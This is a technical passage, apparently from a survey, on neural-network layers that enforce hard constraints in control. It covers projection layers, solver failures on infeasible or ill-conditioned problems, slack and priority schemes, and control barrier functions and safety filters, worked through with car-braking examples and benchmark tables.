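| HardNet-Aff | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| RAYEN | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Soft-Radial Projection | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

Soft-Radial Projection was best or tied for best in every column, but it clearly beat RAYEN only in the first. GLinSAT, an iterative layer, came close in that column with 0.68, but took about half an hour to train, compared with 15 seconds. The HardNet-Aff figures come from an adapted version, because these problems have more constraints than the original formula allows.

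RAYEN also provides no gradient for distance along the ray, but it did just as well in the taxi task, so that gradient can't be what matters there. Orthogonal projection probably did worse because it can remove the gradient in many directions at once, while RAYEN removes it in only one, however many outputs there are. With the limits y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ ≤ 0, for example, orthogonal projection maps every raw output with two positive coordinates to (0, 0), so neither coordinate receives a gradient.

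### When the best output is on the boundary

Soft-Radial Projection's outputs never reach the boundary of the feasible set, where the best output often lies. For example, a car may have to turn as sharply as its limit allows. Similarly, if a linear cost has a minimum, that minimum is always on the boundary.

Schneider and Kuhn answer that the layer can get as close to the best value as one likes. To do so, the raw output has to grow without limit, and real networks keep it bounded, for instance by penalising large weights. They therefore bound the loss in quality. If the raw output can be at most M away from the interior point, and the best output is a distance t from that point with t ≤ M, the cost exceeds its minimum by at most

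L · (1 − r(M²)) · t,

where L is the fastest rate at which the cost can change. In the disc example, 1 − r(M²) is 0.09 for M = 3 and about 0.009 for M = 10. If the disc's radius represented the lane-keeping limit of 3 m/s², a network with M = 10 could command up to about 2.97 m/s². Few drivers would notice the difference. The gap isn't a dependable safety margin, though, because it shrinks as the raw output grows.

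To test this objection, Schneider and Kuhn trained networks on 1,024 quadratic problems whose solutions all lay on the boundary, and measured how much of the possible improvement over the interior point each network missed. Their layer, Soft-Radial Projection, missed 6.4% and RAYEN missed 5.3%. They then limited the raw outputs to M = 16 and used a version of RAYEN's rule that stayed the same distance inside the boundary as their layer. Soft-Radial Projection missed 6.5% and the modified RAYEN missed 5.5%. The difference probably comes less from the distance to the boundary than from the difficulty of training raw outputs to become large. Schneider and Kuhn accept that a one-to-one map does not guarantee better results in such cases.

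### Training with the layer or adding it later

Since projection can disrupt training, a designer might train an ordinary network and add the layer afterwards. Schneider and Kuhn compared the two approaches on quadratic problems with 12 variables. The table shows how far the average objective value was from the optimum, relative to the optimal value.

| Training method | Soft-Radial Projection | RAYEN |
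|---|---|---|
| 50 passes with the layer | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 20 passes without the layer, which is then added | 23.7% | 17.6% |
| 20 passes without the layer, then 30 with it | 2.9% | 3.6% |

Adding the layer without further training made the gap several times larger. Part of the difference may come from training for 20 passes instead of 50, and the first 20 used a different loss, the squared distance to the known solutions. Soft-Radial Projection did worse than RAYEN here because it also moves outputs that are already feasible. The last row is more useful to a designer with an existing network, since 30 passes of fine-tuning recovered almost all the lost quality.

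Grontas and colleagues keep their layer, Πnet, throughout training because adding it later may make training unstable or the results worse. An appendix to their paper describes problems with a linear objective where training without the layer is impossible. For example, minimising −y subject to y ≤ 1 has the solution y = 1, but without the constraint, training would increase y without limit. This argument applies when the network learns by minimising the problem's objective. A network that imitates an expert has feasible targets, so it can learn sensible outputs without the layer.

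Min and Azizan compared HardNet-Aff with a safety filter in a simulation of a wheeled vehicle avoiding two obstacles. Both used control barrier functions, and neither violated a constraint. The filter corrected a standard controller designed without regard to the obstacles, and its average cost was 948. HardNet-Aff corrected the same controller plus a trained network, and its average cost was 519. This shows that learning to plan around obstacles helps, but not how much of the improvement came from having the layer in place during training. A fairer test would add the layer after training to the network trained without it, which had a cost of 422 but violated the constraints heavily. Training took about six hours with HardNet-Aff and a little over four without it.

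Training with the layer in place can reduce safety if the layer later fails in operation, because nothing in training keeps the raw output near the feasible set, and it may be a poor substitute. In the disc example, raw outputs of (0, 1.1) and (0, 3) have the same loss. Adding a small penalty proportional to the distance between the raw and projected outputs would help, and would also restore an inward gradient outside the disc.

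## Empty feasible sets and solvers that stop early

A constraint layer protects a machine only if a feasible output exists at every step and the layer returns it in time. That is the first premise of the argument from constrained outputs to a safe machine, and it can fail in four ways:

- The constraints contradict each other, so no feasible output exists.
- Feasible outputs exist, but the solver stops before reaching one.
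- The solver takes longer than the machine can wait.
- The solver finishes, but rounding errors leave a small violation.

Better solvers and faster processors reduce early stopping, delays and rounding errors. They cannot help when the constraints contradict each other.

### Constraints that contradict each other

The earlier car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry 40 metres ahead, and its braking is limited to 4 m/s². Suppose a second constraint requires it to brake hard enough to stop before any obstacle. Stopping from speed v within a distance d takes a deceleration of at least v²/2d, which here is 5 m/s². No command satisfies both constraints, so the feasible set is empty.

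*Elastic ODYN* (Papatheodorou, Rojas et al., 2026) describes such conflicts as frequent in robotics and attributes them to modelling errors, disturbances and competing tasks. Most trainable QP layers still assume that a feasible point exists. When the feasible set is empty, the most dangerous outcome is that the solver returns an ordinary-looking number. Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond NaN*, found that qpth, the solver library behind OptNet, returned a value without any warning when the inequalities had no solution. They first noticed this in a simulated speed planner for a car. CVXPY, a general-purpose optimisation tool, correctly reported an equivalent problem as infeasible.

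Substituting a solver's output into the constraints would reveal a violation, but not whether a feasible output exists. The difference matters because more computing time helps if the solver stopped early but not if the feasible set is empty. *EIQP* (Wu, Xiao and Braatz, 2025) presents a quadratic programming (QP) solver that distinguishes the two cases. The solver adds two variables, τ and κ, to the optimality conditions. If the QP has a solution, κ shrinks to zero and τ stays positive. If the constraints contradict each other, τ shrinks and κ stays positive. After its last iteration, the solver reports infeasibility if τ is less than κ.

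On random infeasible QPs, EIQP detected every case. MATLAB's quadprog missed many, and OSQP missed some even with a limit of 500,000 iterations. However, each problem was infeasible because it required a quantity to be at most b and also at least b + 1. A machine's feasible set often shrinks gradually before it vanishes, so its constraints conflict only slightly at first, and small conflicts are harder to detect.

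### Stopping after a fixed number of rounds

Πnet stops after a fixed number of rounds, at a point that satisfies the equalities but may satisfy the inequalities only approximately. Grontas and colleagues claim that its outputs are feasible by design, but this depends on how fast the violation shrinks. For flat-sided feasible sets, it shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round, so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes about the same number of additional rounds. For general convex sets, the known bound is much weaker, and each decimal place can take ten times as many rounds as the one before.

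Grontas and colleagues choose the number of rounds by testing values between 50 and 400 on 150 sample inputs, with random numbers in place of the network's raw outputs. This is a sensible way to tune the layer, but it doesn't bound the violation for every input, because a raw output further from the feasible set can leave a larger violation. In the one-variable problem with a limit of 1, stopping Πnet at the eighth round gives 1.008 for a raw output of 1.2, but 1.066 for a raw output of 3. Scaled to the lane-keeping limit of 3 m/s², the excess rises from about 0.02 to 0.2 m/s². The violation may therefore be largest on unfamiliar inputs, where raw outputs are least predictable.

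When a solver stops early, the objective value is a poor indicator of constraint violations. Grontas and colleagues trained a network with 50 rounds and then ran it with fewer. The violations grew as the number of rounds fell, but the objective value hardly changed until they cut the number to about two.

### Margins, units and rounding

An engineer can compensate for an inexact solver by tightening the constraint. If the true limit is Gz ≤ h, the layer enforces Gz ≤ h − δ, so an output that violates the tightened constraint by up to δ still meets the true limit. This restores the guarantee if someone has proved that the violation is at most δ for every input, and if the tightened set still contains a point. Without such a proof, the margin only makes violations of the true limit less likely. Equalities leave no room for a margin, but Πnet satisfies them without tightening.

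The size of δ also depends on the units. Grontas and colleagues accept violations of up to 10⁻³ in their benchmark and see little benefit in going below 10⁻⁵. For a sideways acceleration limit of 3 m/s², an error of 10⁻³ m/s² is negligible. But the same limit written as a curvature is 3/v², or about 0.0033 m⁻¹ at 30 m/s, and exceeding it by 0.001 m⁻¹ raises the sideways acceleration from 3 to 3.9 m/s². Multiplying the curvature constraint by v² before solving avoids the problem.

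Closed-form layers such as HardNet-Aff and RAYEN can't stop early, but their results still have rounding errors. Networks often use single-precision numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. The error is usually far too small to affect a car, and a tiny margin covers it. Rounding becomes a problem when the equations are close to having no unique solution, because small errors in the coefficients then cause large errors in the result.

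### Deadlines

A late command can be as bad as a wrong one. Many solvers have a maximum number of iterations, which limits the delay, but Wu and colleagues call this "cheating" because the result at the cutoff may have any accuracy. They require a solver either to reach a stated accuracy or to report infeasibility before the next command is due. EIQP's number of iterations depends only on the number of constraints n, counting those that keep variables non-negative, and the accuracy ε:

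N = ⌈log((n + 1)/ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1))⌉

With 15 constraints and an accuracy of 10⁻⁶, the number of iterations, N, is 152. Common interior-point solvers usually need fewer than 50, but they have no guaranteed maximum and sometimes diverge. For a vehicle, a known maximum matters more than a faster average. The theorem fixes the number of iterations but not the time each one takes. Wu and colleagues measured the time on a desktop computer, so a manufacturer would still need a worst-case timing analysis for the vehicle's processor.

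A simulated aircraft controller needed a command every 50 milliseconds. Planning 10 steps ahead took 8.7 milliseconds and violated no constraints. Planning 20 steps ahead took 47.6 milliseconds and left an average violation of 0.0009. At 25 steps, the solver missed the deadline, taking 86.3 milliseconds, and the average violation rose to 0.0103. Longer plans made the equations more sensitive to numerical error. A stricter accuracy setting could remove the violations, but the solver would take longer.

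Median times, which most papers emphasise, are a poor guide to whether a solver will meet a deadline. In one test by Grontas and colleagues, on convex problems with 1,000 variables, OSQP had a median time of 60 milliseconds and a maximum of 950 when it reused earlier calculations. Set-up on the first call may explain the maximum, but designers have to allow for that too. Πnet's median was 6.3 milliseconds and its maximum 14.5.

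### Inputs that make the equations singular

Some failures start in the network itself. Wong, Kinsey and colleagues studied optimisation layers whose equality constraints Az = b depend on the network's input. Their solver works only if the matrix A is far from singular, meaning that no equation is close to a combination of the others. They showed that an attacker can construct inputs that make A singular, including images that look much like ordinary ones. The solver then returns NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. In the speed planner, which reads traffic signs, such failures could also occur without an attacker.

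Their defence limits the condition number of A, which is the ratio of the largest factor by which A stretches space to the smallest. Before the solver runs, the defence raises any factor that is too small, which keeps the condition number at or below a chosen bound B. With B set to 2, 10, 100 or 200, none of the attacks produced an undefined output.

However, the defence works by changing the constraint. Suppose the equations are z₁ = 1 and 0.001z₂ = 0.01, which have the solution (1, 10) and a condition number of 1,000. With B = 100, the defence replaces 0.001 with 0.01, and the solver returns (1, 1), which satisfies the new equations but not the original ones. The paper proves that the relative error is at most the original condition number divided by B. This bound is 10 in the example and grows without limit as A approaches a singular matrix. Wong, Kinsey and colleagues suggest passing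 the bound to the rest of the system, which could then reject the output.

The defence therefore guarantees a numerical output, but does not guarantee that the output satisfies the intended constraint. It also does not handle contradictory inequalities, which the paper leaves to future work. Where the task allows, it is safer to fix A in advance so that no input can change it.

### Slack variables

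A penalized slack variable lets the layer violate a constraint, so a solution always exists. The form of the penalty matters even when the original constraints are compatible. In the one-variable layer with a proposal of 1.2, slack s ≥ 0 changes the limit from z ≤ 1 to z ≤ 1 + s. If the penalty is s²/(2γ), the solution is z = (1 + 1.2γ)/(1 + γ). This exceeds 1 for every positive γ, so the layer violates the original limit even though z = 1 would satisfy it. For γ = 0.01, z is about 1.002.

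With a penalty of ρs, the solution is exactly 1 as long as ρ is at least 0.2, the constraint's multiplier in the original problem. *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (2025) proves more generally that if the original QP is feasible and ρ is large enough, adding slack doesn't change the solution. But how large ρ must be depends on the input. If ρ stays at 0.2 and the network proposes 1.5, the layer returns 1.3. To keep the guarantee, the designer needs a ρ that exceeds the multiplier for every possible input.

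Papatheodorou and colleagues use the squared penalty because it gives smoother gradients for training. Their solver returns the violation of each constraint and lets the user choose which constraints may have slack. On a standard set of difficult quadratic programs, allowing slack reduced the solver's failure rate from 15.5% to 3.9% at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, but only from 16.5% to 15.5% at 10⁻⁹. They tested the method only in simulation.

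For the car approaching the lorry, penalising the squared violations of both constraints with high, equal weights gives a deceleration of about 4.5 m/s², which violates each constraint by 0.5. Allowing slack on the stopping constraint alone gives 4 m/s² and a shortfall of 1. The second result is more useful if 4 m/s² is all the tyres can deliver, because commanding 4.5 would then have no additional effect. Constraints without slack remain hard. A constraint with slack is guaranteed only when its penalty is high enough and a feasible output exists, but the rest of the system can at least detect a violation from the non-zero slack.

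### Priority orders

Slack lets a solver trade a violation of one constraint against a violation of another, while a priority order specifies which constraint takes precedence. *PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) replaces the QP with a series of projections onto one linear constraint at a time, using the half-space formula. The layer applies the lowest-ranked constraint first and the highest-ranked last, so a later correction can override an earlier one. The designer may leave some constraints unranked relative to each other, such as the left and right edges of a lane. The network produces several commands and corrects each in a different permitted order. It then uses one of the results or averages them.

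Under PoSafeNet's guarantee, a constraint fails only when a higher-ranked one overrides it. Even this guarantee needs a further condition, because projecting onto the constraints one at a time can miss a point that satisfies them all. Suppose the constraints are y₁ ≤ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1, and the raw output is (1, −1). The first projection gives (0, −1), and the second gives (1, 0), which breaks the first constraint. Projecting in the reverse order gives (0, −0.5), which breaks the second. The point (0, 1) satisfies both, and orthogonal projection onto the whole feasible set would return it. Repeating the two projections would also approach (0, 1), but PoSafeNet makes only one pass.

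To rule this out, Wong, Xiao and Rus write each constraint as aᵀy ≥ c and require that the vectors a of any two unranked constraints have a non-negative dot product. Each correction then moves the output in a direction that can't reduce the other constrained quantity. The vectors in the example, (−1, 0) and (1, 1), have a dot product of −1.

If this condition holds for every pair, a single pass satisfies all the constraints, so a feasible output must exist. The method can therefore guarantee that every constraint is satisfied only when the constraints don't conflict. When they conflict, the guarantee depends on the ranking.

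In the first experiment, a simulated wheeled robot had to get past three round obstacles, none ranked above another. The comparison included BarrierNet, which ends in a QP built from control barrier functions, and two related networks, DFBNet and ABNet. Each network made 100 runs with noise in its commands. The safety margin is the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius, so it is negative inside an obstacle.

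| Network | Runs with a command at every step | Worst safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 100% | −81.0 |
| DFBNet without slack | 78% | −80.8 |
| DFBNet with slack | 100% | 0.14 |
| BarrierNet without slack | 44% | −44.0 |
| BarrierNet with slack | 83% | −0.00002 |
| ABNet without slack | 35% | −61.3 |
| PoSafeNet, one order | 100% | 0.00 |
| PoSafeNet, average | 100% | 1.63 |

PoSafeNet avoided every obstacle and was faster than the QP-based networks, taking 0.28 seconds per run with one order, compared with about 7 seconds for BarrierNet. But the middle column measures only whether the network produced a command, which is why even the plain network scores 100%. PoSafeNet's formula almost always returns a command, so its 100% is not evidence that its constraints were compatible.

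BarrierNet's 44% failure rate is also weak evidence of contradictory constraints. Wong, Xiao and Rus state that they designed this task to meet their condition, which guarantees that some command satisfies all three constraints. The expert that supplied the training data also solved a QP with all three. BarrierNet's failures may instead have come from numerical problems, or from states unlike the expert's. Numerical problems would also explain why it still failed in 17% of runs with slack, which should guarantee a solution if it covers every constraint. The QP layers used qpth, so some of the successful runs could also contain silent failures.

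In the second experiment, a two-jointed robot arm had to stay within its joint limits and, as a lower priority, avoid an obstacle. PoSafeNet did both in every run. BarrierNet with slack kept the arm within its joint limits, but the arm entered the obstacle. Without slack, BarrierNet's solver returned a command at every step, yet the arm still exceeded its joint limits.

The conflict is clearer in the driving experiment, where networks received images from a simulated front camera and had to pass two obstacles near the middle of the lane. Avoiding a collision took priority over staying in the lane.

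| Network | Runs with a crash | Time outside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 85% | 2% |
| DFBNet with lane constraint | 0% | 38% |
| DFBNet without it | 0% | 38% |
| BarrierNet with lane constraint | 100% | 0% |
| BarrierNet without it | 0% | 29% |
| ABNet with lane constraint | 75% | 7% |
| ABNet without it | 0% | 31% |
| PoSafeNet, one order | 0% | 37% |
| PoSafeNet, average | 0% | 20% |
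| PoSafeNet, lane ranked above obstacles | 59% | 0% |

BarrierNet stayed in its lane but crashed in every run, and removing the lane constraint eliminated the crashes. PoSafeNet could also avoid crashes while keeping the lane constraint. With one ordering of the constraints, it spent more time outside the lane than BarrierNet did without the lane constraint, but it strayed a much shorter distance. The outcome depends heavily on the order the designer chooses, since the same constraints in the wrong order caused crashes in most runs (last row).

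Wong, Xiao and Rus acknowledge that the driving task may violate their theorem's conditions, and that its safety results are therefore empirical. For example, the left and right lane edges require opposite corrections, so their vectors have a negative dot product. The version that averages commands stayed in its lane best but has weaker theoretical support, because averaging needs further assumptions. Completing 100 runs without a crash is encouraging, but a system with a true crash rate of 3% would still do so about one time in twenty.

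For the car approaching the lorry, ranking the stopping constraint highest gives a braking command of 5 m/s². This is the right command if 4 m/s² was a limit for comfort. If it was the limit of the tyres' grip, the car cannot brake that hard, however the constraints are ranked.

### Backup commands

Wu and colleagues recommend switching to a backup controller when the solver reports that no feasible command exists. Wong, Kinsey and colleagues object that a fixed default action can be dangerous in driving because the safest action depends on the traffic. Braking hard, for example, is a poor default if a lorry is close behind. They also argue that no rule can supply a safe default because there are infinitely many situations, but that doesn't follow, since a rule can take the situation into account, such as by braking as hard as the gap behind allows.

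With a backup controller, the system guarantees only that each command either satisfies the constraints or comes from the backup. Someone must then show that the backup is safe when it takes over in any state where the layer might fail, including by missing a deadline or producing an undefined output.

Sometimes no backup is safe. Even if the car brakes at 4 m/s² as soon as the lorry comes into view, it hits the lorry at about 9 m/s. The car could have stopped in time from 17.9 m/s, so the constraint needed to limit it to that speed before the lorry appeared.

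## From an allowed command to a trajectory that stays safe

The earlier car could hit a lorry without ever exceeding its braking limit, and a constraint that covers only the next moment doesn't prevent this either. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry and can brake at no more than 8 m/s². It needs 20²/(2·8) = 25 metres to stop. At a gap of 24 metres, the car still satisfies the constraint "no collision in the next tenth of a second", because it covers only 2 metres in that time. But even with full braking, it would now hit the lorry at 4 m/s. A layer that enforced only this constraint would let the car hold its speed until the gap was 2 metres, and full braking from there would only slow it to about 19 m/s before impact.

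### Forward invariance

A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define safety as the forward invariance of a chosen set. For the car, a natural choice is the set of states from which it can still stop. With d for the gap and v for the speed, these are the states where

h = d − v²/(2·8) ≥ 0.

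The value of h is the distance that would remain between the car and the lorry after an emergency stop starting now. A car that holds its speed eventually leaves this set, so the commands must keep it inside.

To see which commands do so, let b be the braking. The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate b, so

dh/dt = −v + vb/8 = v(b/8 − 1).

Full braking keeps h constant, and anything gentler makes it fall. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a set of this kind is invariant exactly when h never falls at the boundary, where h = 0. Enforcing only this condition would leave the car unrestricted until the last possible moment and then require full braking. Some later methods required h never to fall anywhere in the set, which would force this car to brake fully at any distance from the lorry.

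A control barrier function (CBF) allows something in between. The condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where the gain α is a positive number. The margin h may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If it fell as fast as the condition allows, it would follow the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which never goes below zero. The function h counts as a CBF if some available command satisfies the condition in every state considered.

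For the moving car, the condition becomes

b ≥ 8(1 − αh/v).

At a gap of 30 metres, h is 5. With a gain of 1 per second, the car must brake at 6 m/s² or harder at that distance, while at 45 metres it may hold its speed. With a gain of 5 per second, it could still accelerate at 2 m/s² at 30 metres and would have to brake only once the gap fell below 29 metres. The gain thus determines how early the braking starts. At h = 0, the required braking is 8 m/s² for any gain, which is the most the car can deliver, so a permitted command exists everywhere in the set, at least in this model.

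Ames and colleagues state the general result for systems whose rates of change are linear in the command. The CBF condition is then also linear in the command, so it defines a half-space, and a projection layer can enforce it with the formula for one linear constraint. When added to an existing controller, this layer is a safety filter that changes a proposed command only when the command would break the condition. The theorem also requires the resulting command to vary continuously with the state, which not every constraint layer ensures.

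Ames and colleagues add that the condition pulls a system back if a disturbance pushes it out of the set. This works only if the actuators have capacity to spare. At the 24-metre gap, h is −1 and the condition requires 8.4 m/s² of braking, which is more than the car can produce.

### Choosing the barrier

A converse theorem shows that CBFs aren't unduly restrictive. Under mild conditions, if some controller can keep a closed and bounded set invariant, the function h that defines the set is a CBF on it. The difficult part is finding such a set.

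A fixed time gap to the vehicle in front is a popular choice that fails this test. Drivers learn to keep a gap of about two seconds, and *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) begins its cruise-control example with h = d − 1.8v, where d is the distance to the vehicle in front and v is the car's speed. At the boundary of this set, the car must brake at (v − v_lead)/1.8, where v_lead is the speed of the vehicle in front. For a car at 20 m/s behind a stationary lorry, that is 11 m/s². The car could stop in time from the boundary, 36 metres away, but it couldn't brake hard enough to keep the 1.8-second gap.

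The paper therefore builds a second barrier that accounts for the car's limited braking and for possible braking by the vehicle in front. In simulation, with braking limited to a quarter of gravitational acceleration, the car started slowing earlier and maintained the time gap without exceeding the braking limit.

Ames and colleagues describe a more general method. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and defines h as the smallest safety margin the machine would have if it performed that manoeuvre from now on. For the car braking at 8 m/s², h is d − v²/16, the barrier used above. The manoeuvre doesn't have to be safe from every state, because h is negative wherever it fails. For complicated machines, though, the program has to simulate the manoeuvre and compute how the result changes with the state, which takes a lot of computation when there are many state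 variables.

### Constraints that act through later derivatives

The simplest barrier for the car would be the gap itself, h = d. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the braking command, so the CBF condition places no limit on the command. Differentiating again gives b, the braking command. The number of differentiations needed for the command to appear is called the relative degree, and here it is two. A relative degree of two is common in machines, because constraints usually concern positions while motors and brakes produce forces.

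The standard solution applies the barrier condition twice. First define

ψ = dd/dt + p₁d = p₁d − v, with p₁ > 0.

If ψ never becomes negative, the gap satisfies the CBF condition with gain p₁ and so stays non-negative. Then apply the same condition to ψ itself, with a second gain p₂:

b ≥ p₁v − p₂(p₁d − v).

This does contain the command. A function used in this way is called a higher-order CBF. The method requires both the gap and ψ to be non-negative at the start, so the car must begin at least v/p₁ metres away.

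The method can fail when braking is limited. On the boundary ψ = 0, the required braking is p₁v. With p₁ = 1 and a speed of 20 m/s, that is 20 m/s², but the car can brake at no more than 8 m/s². Lowering p₁ to 0.4 reduces the required braking to 8 m/s², and a permitted command then exists at every speed up to 20 m/s. However, the car must then stay at least 50 metres away at 20 m/s, which is twice its stopping distance. The 2016 cruise-control paper warned that its own construction for higher relative degrees may fail when commands are limited, and called the problem open.

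### BarrierNet's trainable barriers

Fixed gains can make a machine keep further from danger than it needs to. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, let a network choose them. Their final layer solves the QP

minimise ½uᵀH(z)u + F(z)ᵀu

over the commands u, subject to one higher-order CBF constraint for each safety condition and to lower and upper limits on the commands. Here z is what the network observes. Training can adjust three things:

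- F(z), which sets the command that the layer would prefer without constraints.
- H(z), which sets how costly it is to depart from that preference in each direction.
- The gains pᵢ(z), which set how quickly the system may approach each boundary.

The gradients come from the optimality conditions, as in OptNet.

Learning part of a constraint usually weakens its guarantee, but the gain is an exception. When the relative degree is one, every positive gain gives the same condition at h = 0, so the network can learn when to start braking but cannot move the boundary. Xiao and colleagues prove that their layer keeps the system safe if the gains change smoothly enough with z, and suggest producing the gains with sigmoid functions.

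The proof needs more care at relative degree two, because p₁ also determines where the set ψ ≥ 0 lies. At a gap of 30 metres and 20 m/s, ψ is 10 for p₁ = 1 but −5 for p₁ = 0.5. If the network lowered p₁ from 1 to 0.5, the car would suddenly be outside the set that the proof relies on. The exact constraint contains a term for the rate at which p₁ changes, but Xiao and colleagues set that term to zero in their experiments, which is reasonable only if p₁ changes slowly. The theorem also assumes that the QP has a solution, and in the obstacle test described earlier BarrierNet often failed to return one.

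In one simulation, a wheeled robot learned from 100 example trajectories to get around a round obstacle with a radius of 6 metres. Xiao and colleagues then enlarged the obstacle without retraining. An ordinary network drove into it, while BarrierNet and a version with fixed gains both went around. BarrierNet stayed closer to the expert's route, which suggests that the learned gains reduced needless caution. The layer received the obstacle's new size and position directly, so the test did not cover obstacle detection.

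### Barriers that conflict

Two barriers can each have a permitted command in every state and still have none in common. Lane keeping provides an example. Suppose the car is drifting towards the edge of its lane at sideways speed w, with a distance e left. By the same reasoning as for braking, the barrier

h₂ = e − w²/(2·8)

works if the tyres can deliver 8 m/s² sideways. The 2016 paper uses a barrier of this form and shows in simulation that it keeps a car within 0.9 metres of the lane's centre.

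Now suppose the car is 30 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s and drifting sideways at 2 m/s with 0.75 metres to spare. With gains of 1, the first barrier requires at least 6 m/s² of braking and the second at least 6 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The tyres can provide either alone but not both, because the combined acceleration would be at least √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 m/s², which exceeds their total grip limit of 8 m/s².

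Higher gains would delay this conflict but not remove it. If both margins reached zero together, the car would need its full grip in two directions at once, and no command could prevent both violations. The overlap of the two sets therefore cannot be kept invariant, even though each set can be on its own.

A designer can avoid the conflict by dividing the grip between braking and steering in advance. For example, limits of 6.4 m/s² for braking and 4.8 m/s² for steering combine to exactly 8 m/s², since 6.4² + 4.8² = 8². Barriers built with these smaller limits always have a permitted command in common. However, the stopping distance in the barrier rises from 25 to about 31 metres, so the car in the example above would have had to slow down sooner. The 2016 paper treats cruise control and lane keeping separately, assuming a constant forward speed for lane keeping, and leaves their combination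 to future work.

### Recursive feasibility and backup plans

A constraint is recursively feasible if obeying it now guarantees that some command will obey it at the next step too. "No collision in the next tenth of a second" is not recursively feasible. A valid control barrier function (CBF) has this property in continuous time, but a designer has to find the function first.

A predictive safety filter obtains the property by planning. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed such a filter for controllers that learn by trial and error. At each step it looks for a sequence of N commands with four properties:

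- The first command is as close as possible to the one the controller proposed.
- The predicted states follow the model of the machine.
- Every state and command stays within its limits.
- The last state lies in a terminal safe set, from which a known simple controller can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely.

The machine carries out only the first command of the plan, and the filter plans again at the next step. If a valid plan can start with the controller's proposed command, the filter passes that command through unchanged.

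Suppose the terminal set is also invariant under its simple controller. After the first command, the rest of the old plan followed by one command from that controller is a valid new plan. So if a plan exists at the first step, one exists at every later step, provided the model is right. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) proves this for linear systems. Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow terminal sets that aren't invariant, but then a new plan may not exist. If it doesn't, their filter follows the rest of the last successful plan and then switches to the terminal controller.

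For the car, the terminal set can be "standing still in front of the lorry". With steps of 0.1 seconds, the filter lets the car hold 20 m/s at a gap of 30 metres, because the gap after one step would be 28 metres and the car could still stop in that distance. It first intervenes when the gap falls below 27 metres. At 26 metres it requires only about 4 m/s² of braking, whereas the CBF with a gain of 1 requires 7.6. But the car then has no margin left and must brake fully from the next step onwards. The filter intervenes less often than the CBF, but passengers would notice its interventions more.

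The plan also has to be long enough. A 20-step plan covers two seconds, in which the car can lose at most 16 m/s, so at 20 m/s the filter could find no valid plan, even on an empty road. A larger terminal set would solve this. For instance, if the designer already knows that h ≥ 0 is a safe set, a single step is enough. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the usual compromise of combining a small, easily verified terminal set with a longer plan, which extends the region from which the machine can reach that set.

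Planning takes more computation than checking a barrier. According to the same review, the filter's problem is a QP when the dynamics are linear and the limits have flat sides, but it is non-convex when the dynamics are nonlinear. A solver can then fail to find a plan that exists. Model predictive shielding, a variant that needs less computation, simulates one fixed backup manoeuvre after the proposed command instead of searching for a plan. It accepts the command only if the manoeuvre stays within the limits.

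If a gust or a bad starting position puts the machine outside its limits, the basic filter cannot find a plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) extends the filter so that it also guides the machine back within them.

### What happens between time steps

The CBF theorem assumes that the command can change continuously, but a digital controller holds each command until the next update. Suppose the car uses a gain of 20 per second and updates its command every 0.1 seconds. At a gap of 26 metres, h is 1 and the required braking is 8(1 − 20/20) = 0, so the car may hold its speed. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 24 metres and the car can no longer stop in time. The command satisfied the condition when the layer computed it, but with continuous updates the required braking would have risen as the gap shrank.

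A lower gain prevents this. While the car is braking or holding its speed, a constant command does not make h fall any faster as the step goes on, so a step of length Δt removes at most a fraction αΔt of the margin. h therefore stays non-negative if α is at most 1/Δt, which is 10 per second here. This argument fails when the car accelerates, because h then falls faster as the step goes on.

There are other corrections:

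- Add a margin that covers the largest possible fall in h during one step. For the car at a constant 20 m/s, that is 2 metres, and more if it may accelerate.
- Constrain the value of h predicted for the end of the step. This is more accurate, but the constraint is usually no longer linear in the command, and a fast machine could still cross a thin obstacle within the step.
- Compute a new command as soon as the state has changed by a set amount, without waiting for the next regular update.

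Xiao and colleagues suggest the last of these but leave the effect uncorrected in BarrierNet. The effect appeared in their test of cars merging from two roads, where each car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front. When the networks learned from an optimal controller that drove at this limit, the gap could fall slightly below 1.8 seconds. When they learned from a more cautious controller, the gap stayed above the limit for all ten trained networks. A slightly short following gap is harmless, but the same error could cause a collision if the barrier marked the last point at which the car could stop.

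### HardNet's unicycle experiment

Min and Azizan compared HardNet-Aff with a safety filter on a unicycle, a simple model of a wheeled vehicle whose two commands are forward and angular acceleration. The two obstacles were ellipses. Distance to an ellipse has relative degree two in this model, so they used the two-stage construction, which gives one linear constraint per obstacle. Each run lasted 50 steps of 0.02 seconds. The objective rewarded getting close to a target point with little control effort. The violations in the table are totals for each run, averaged over five trained networks.

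| Method | Cost | Worst violation | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller with CBF filter | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
| Plain network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.2 ms |
| Network with penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 | 15.7 ms |
| HardNet-Aff | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |

HardNet-Aff's cost was only about 8% higher than that of the penalty-trained network and DC3, both of which violated the constraints. The layer was about 200 times faster than the filter, which solved a QP at every step.

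However, the experiment doesn't test whether a permitted command continues to exist on a real vehicle. Min and Azizan set no limits on the accelerations, so a barrier could never require more than the vehicle could deliver. Adding such limits, or a third obstacle, would also have broken HardNet-Aff's rank condition.

### Learned barriers on a racing car

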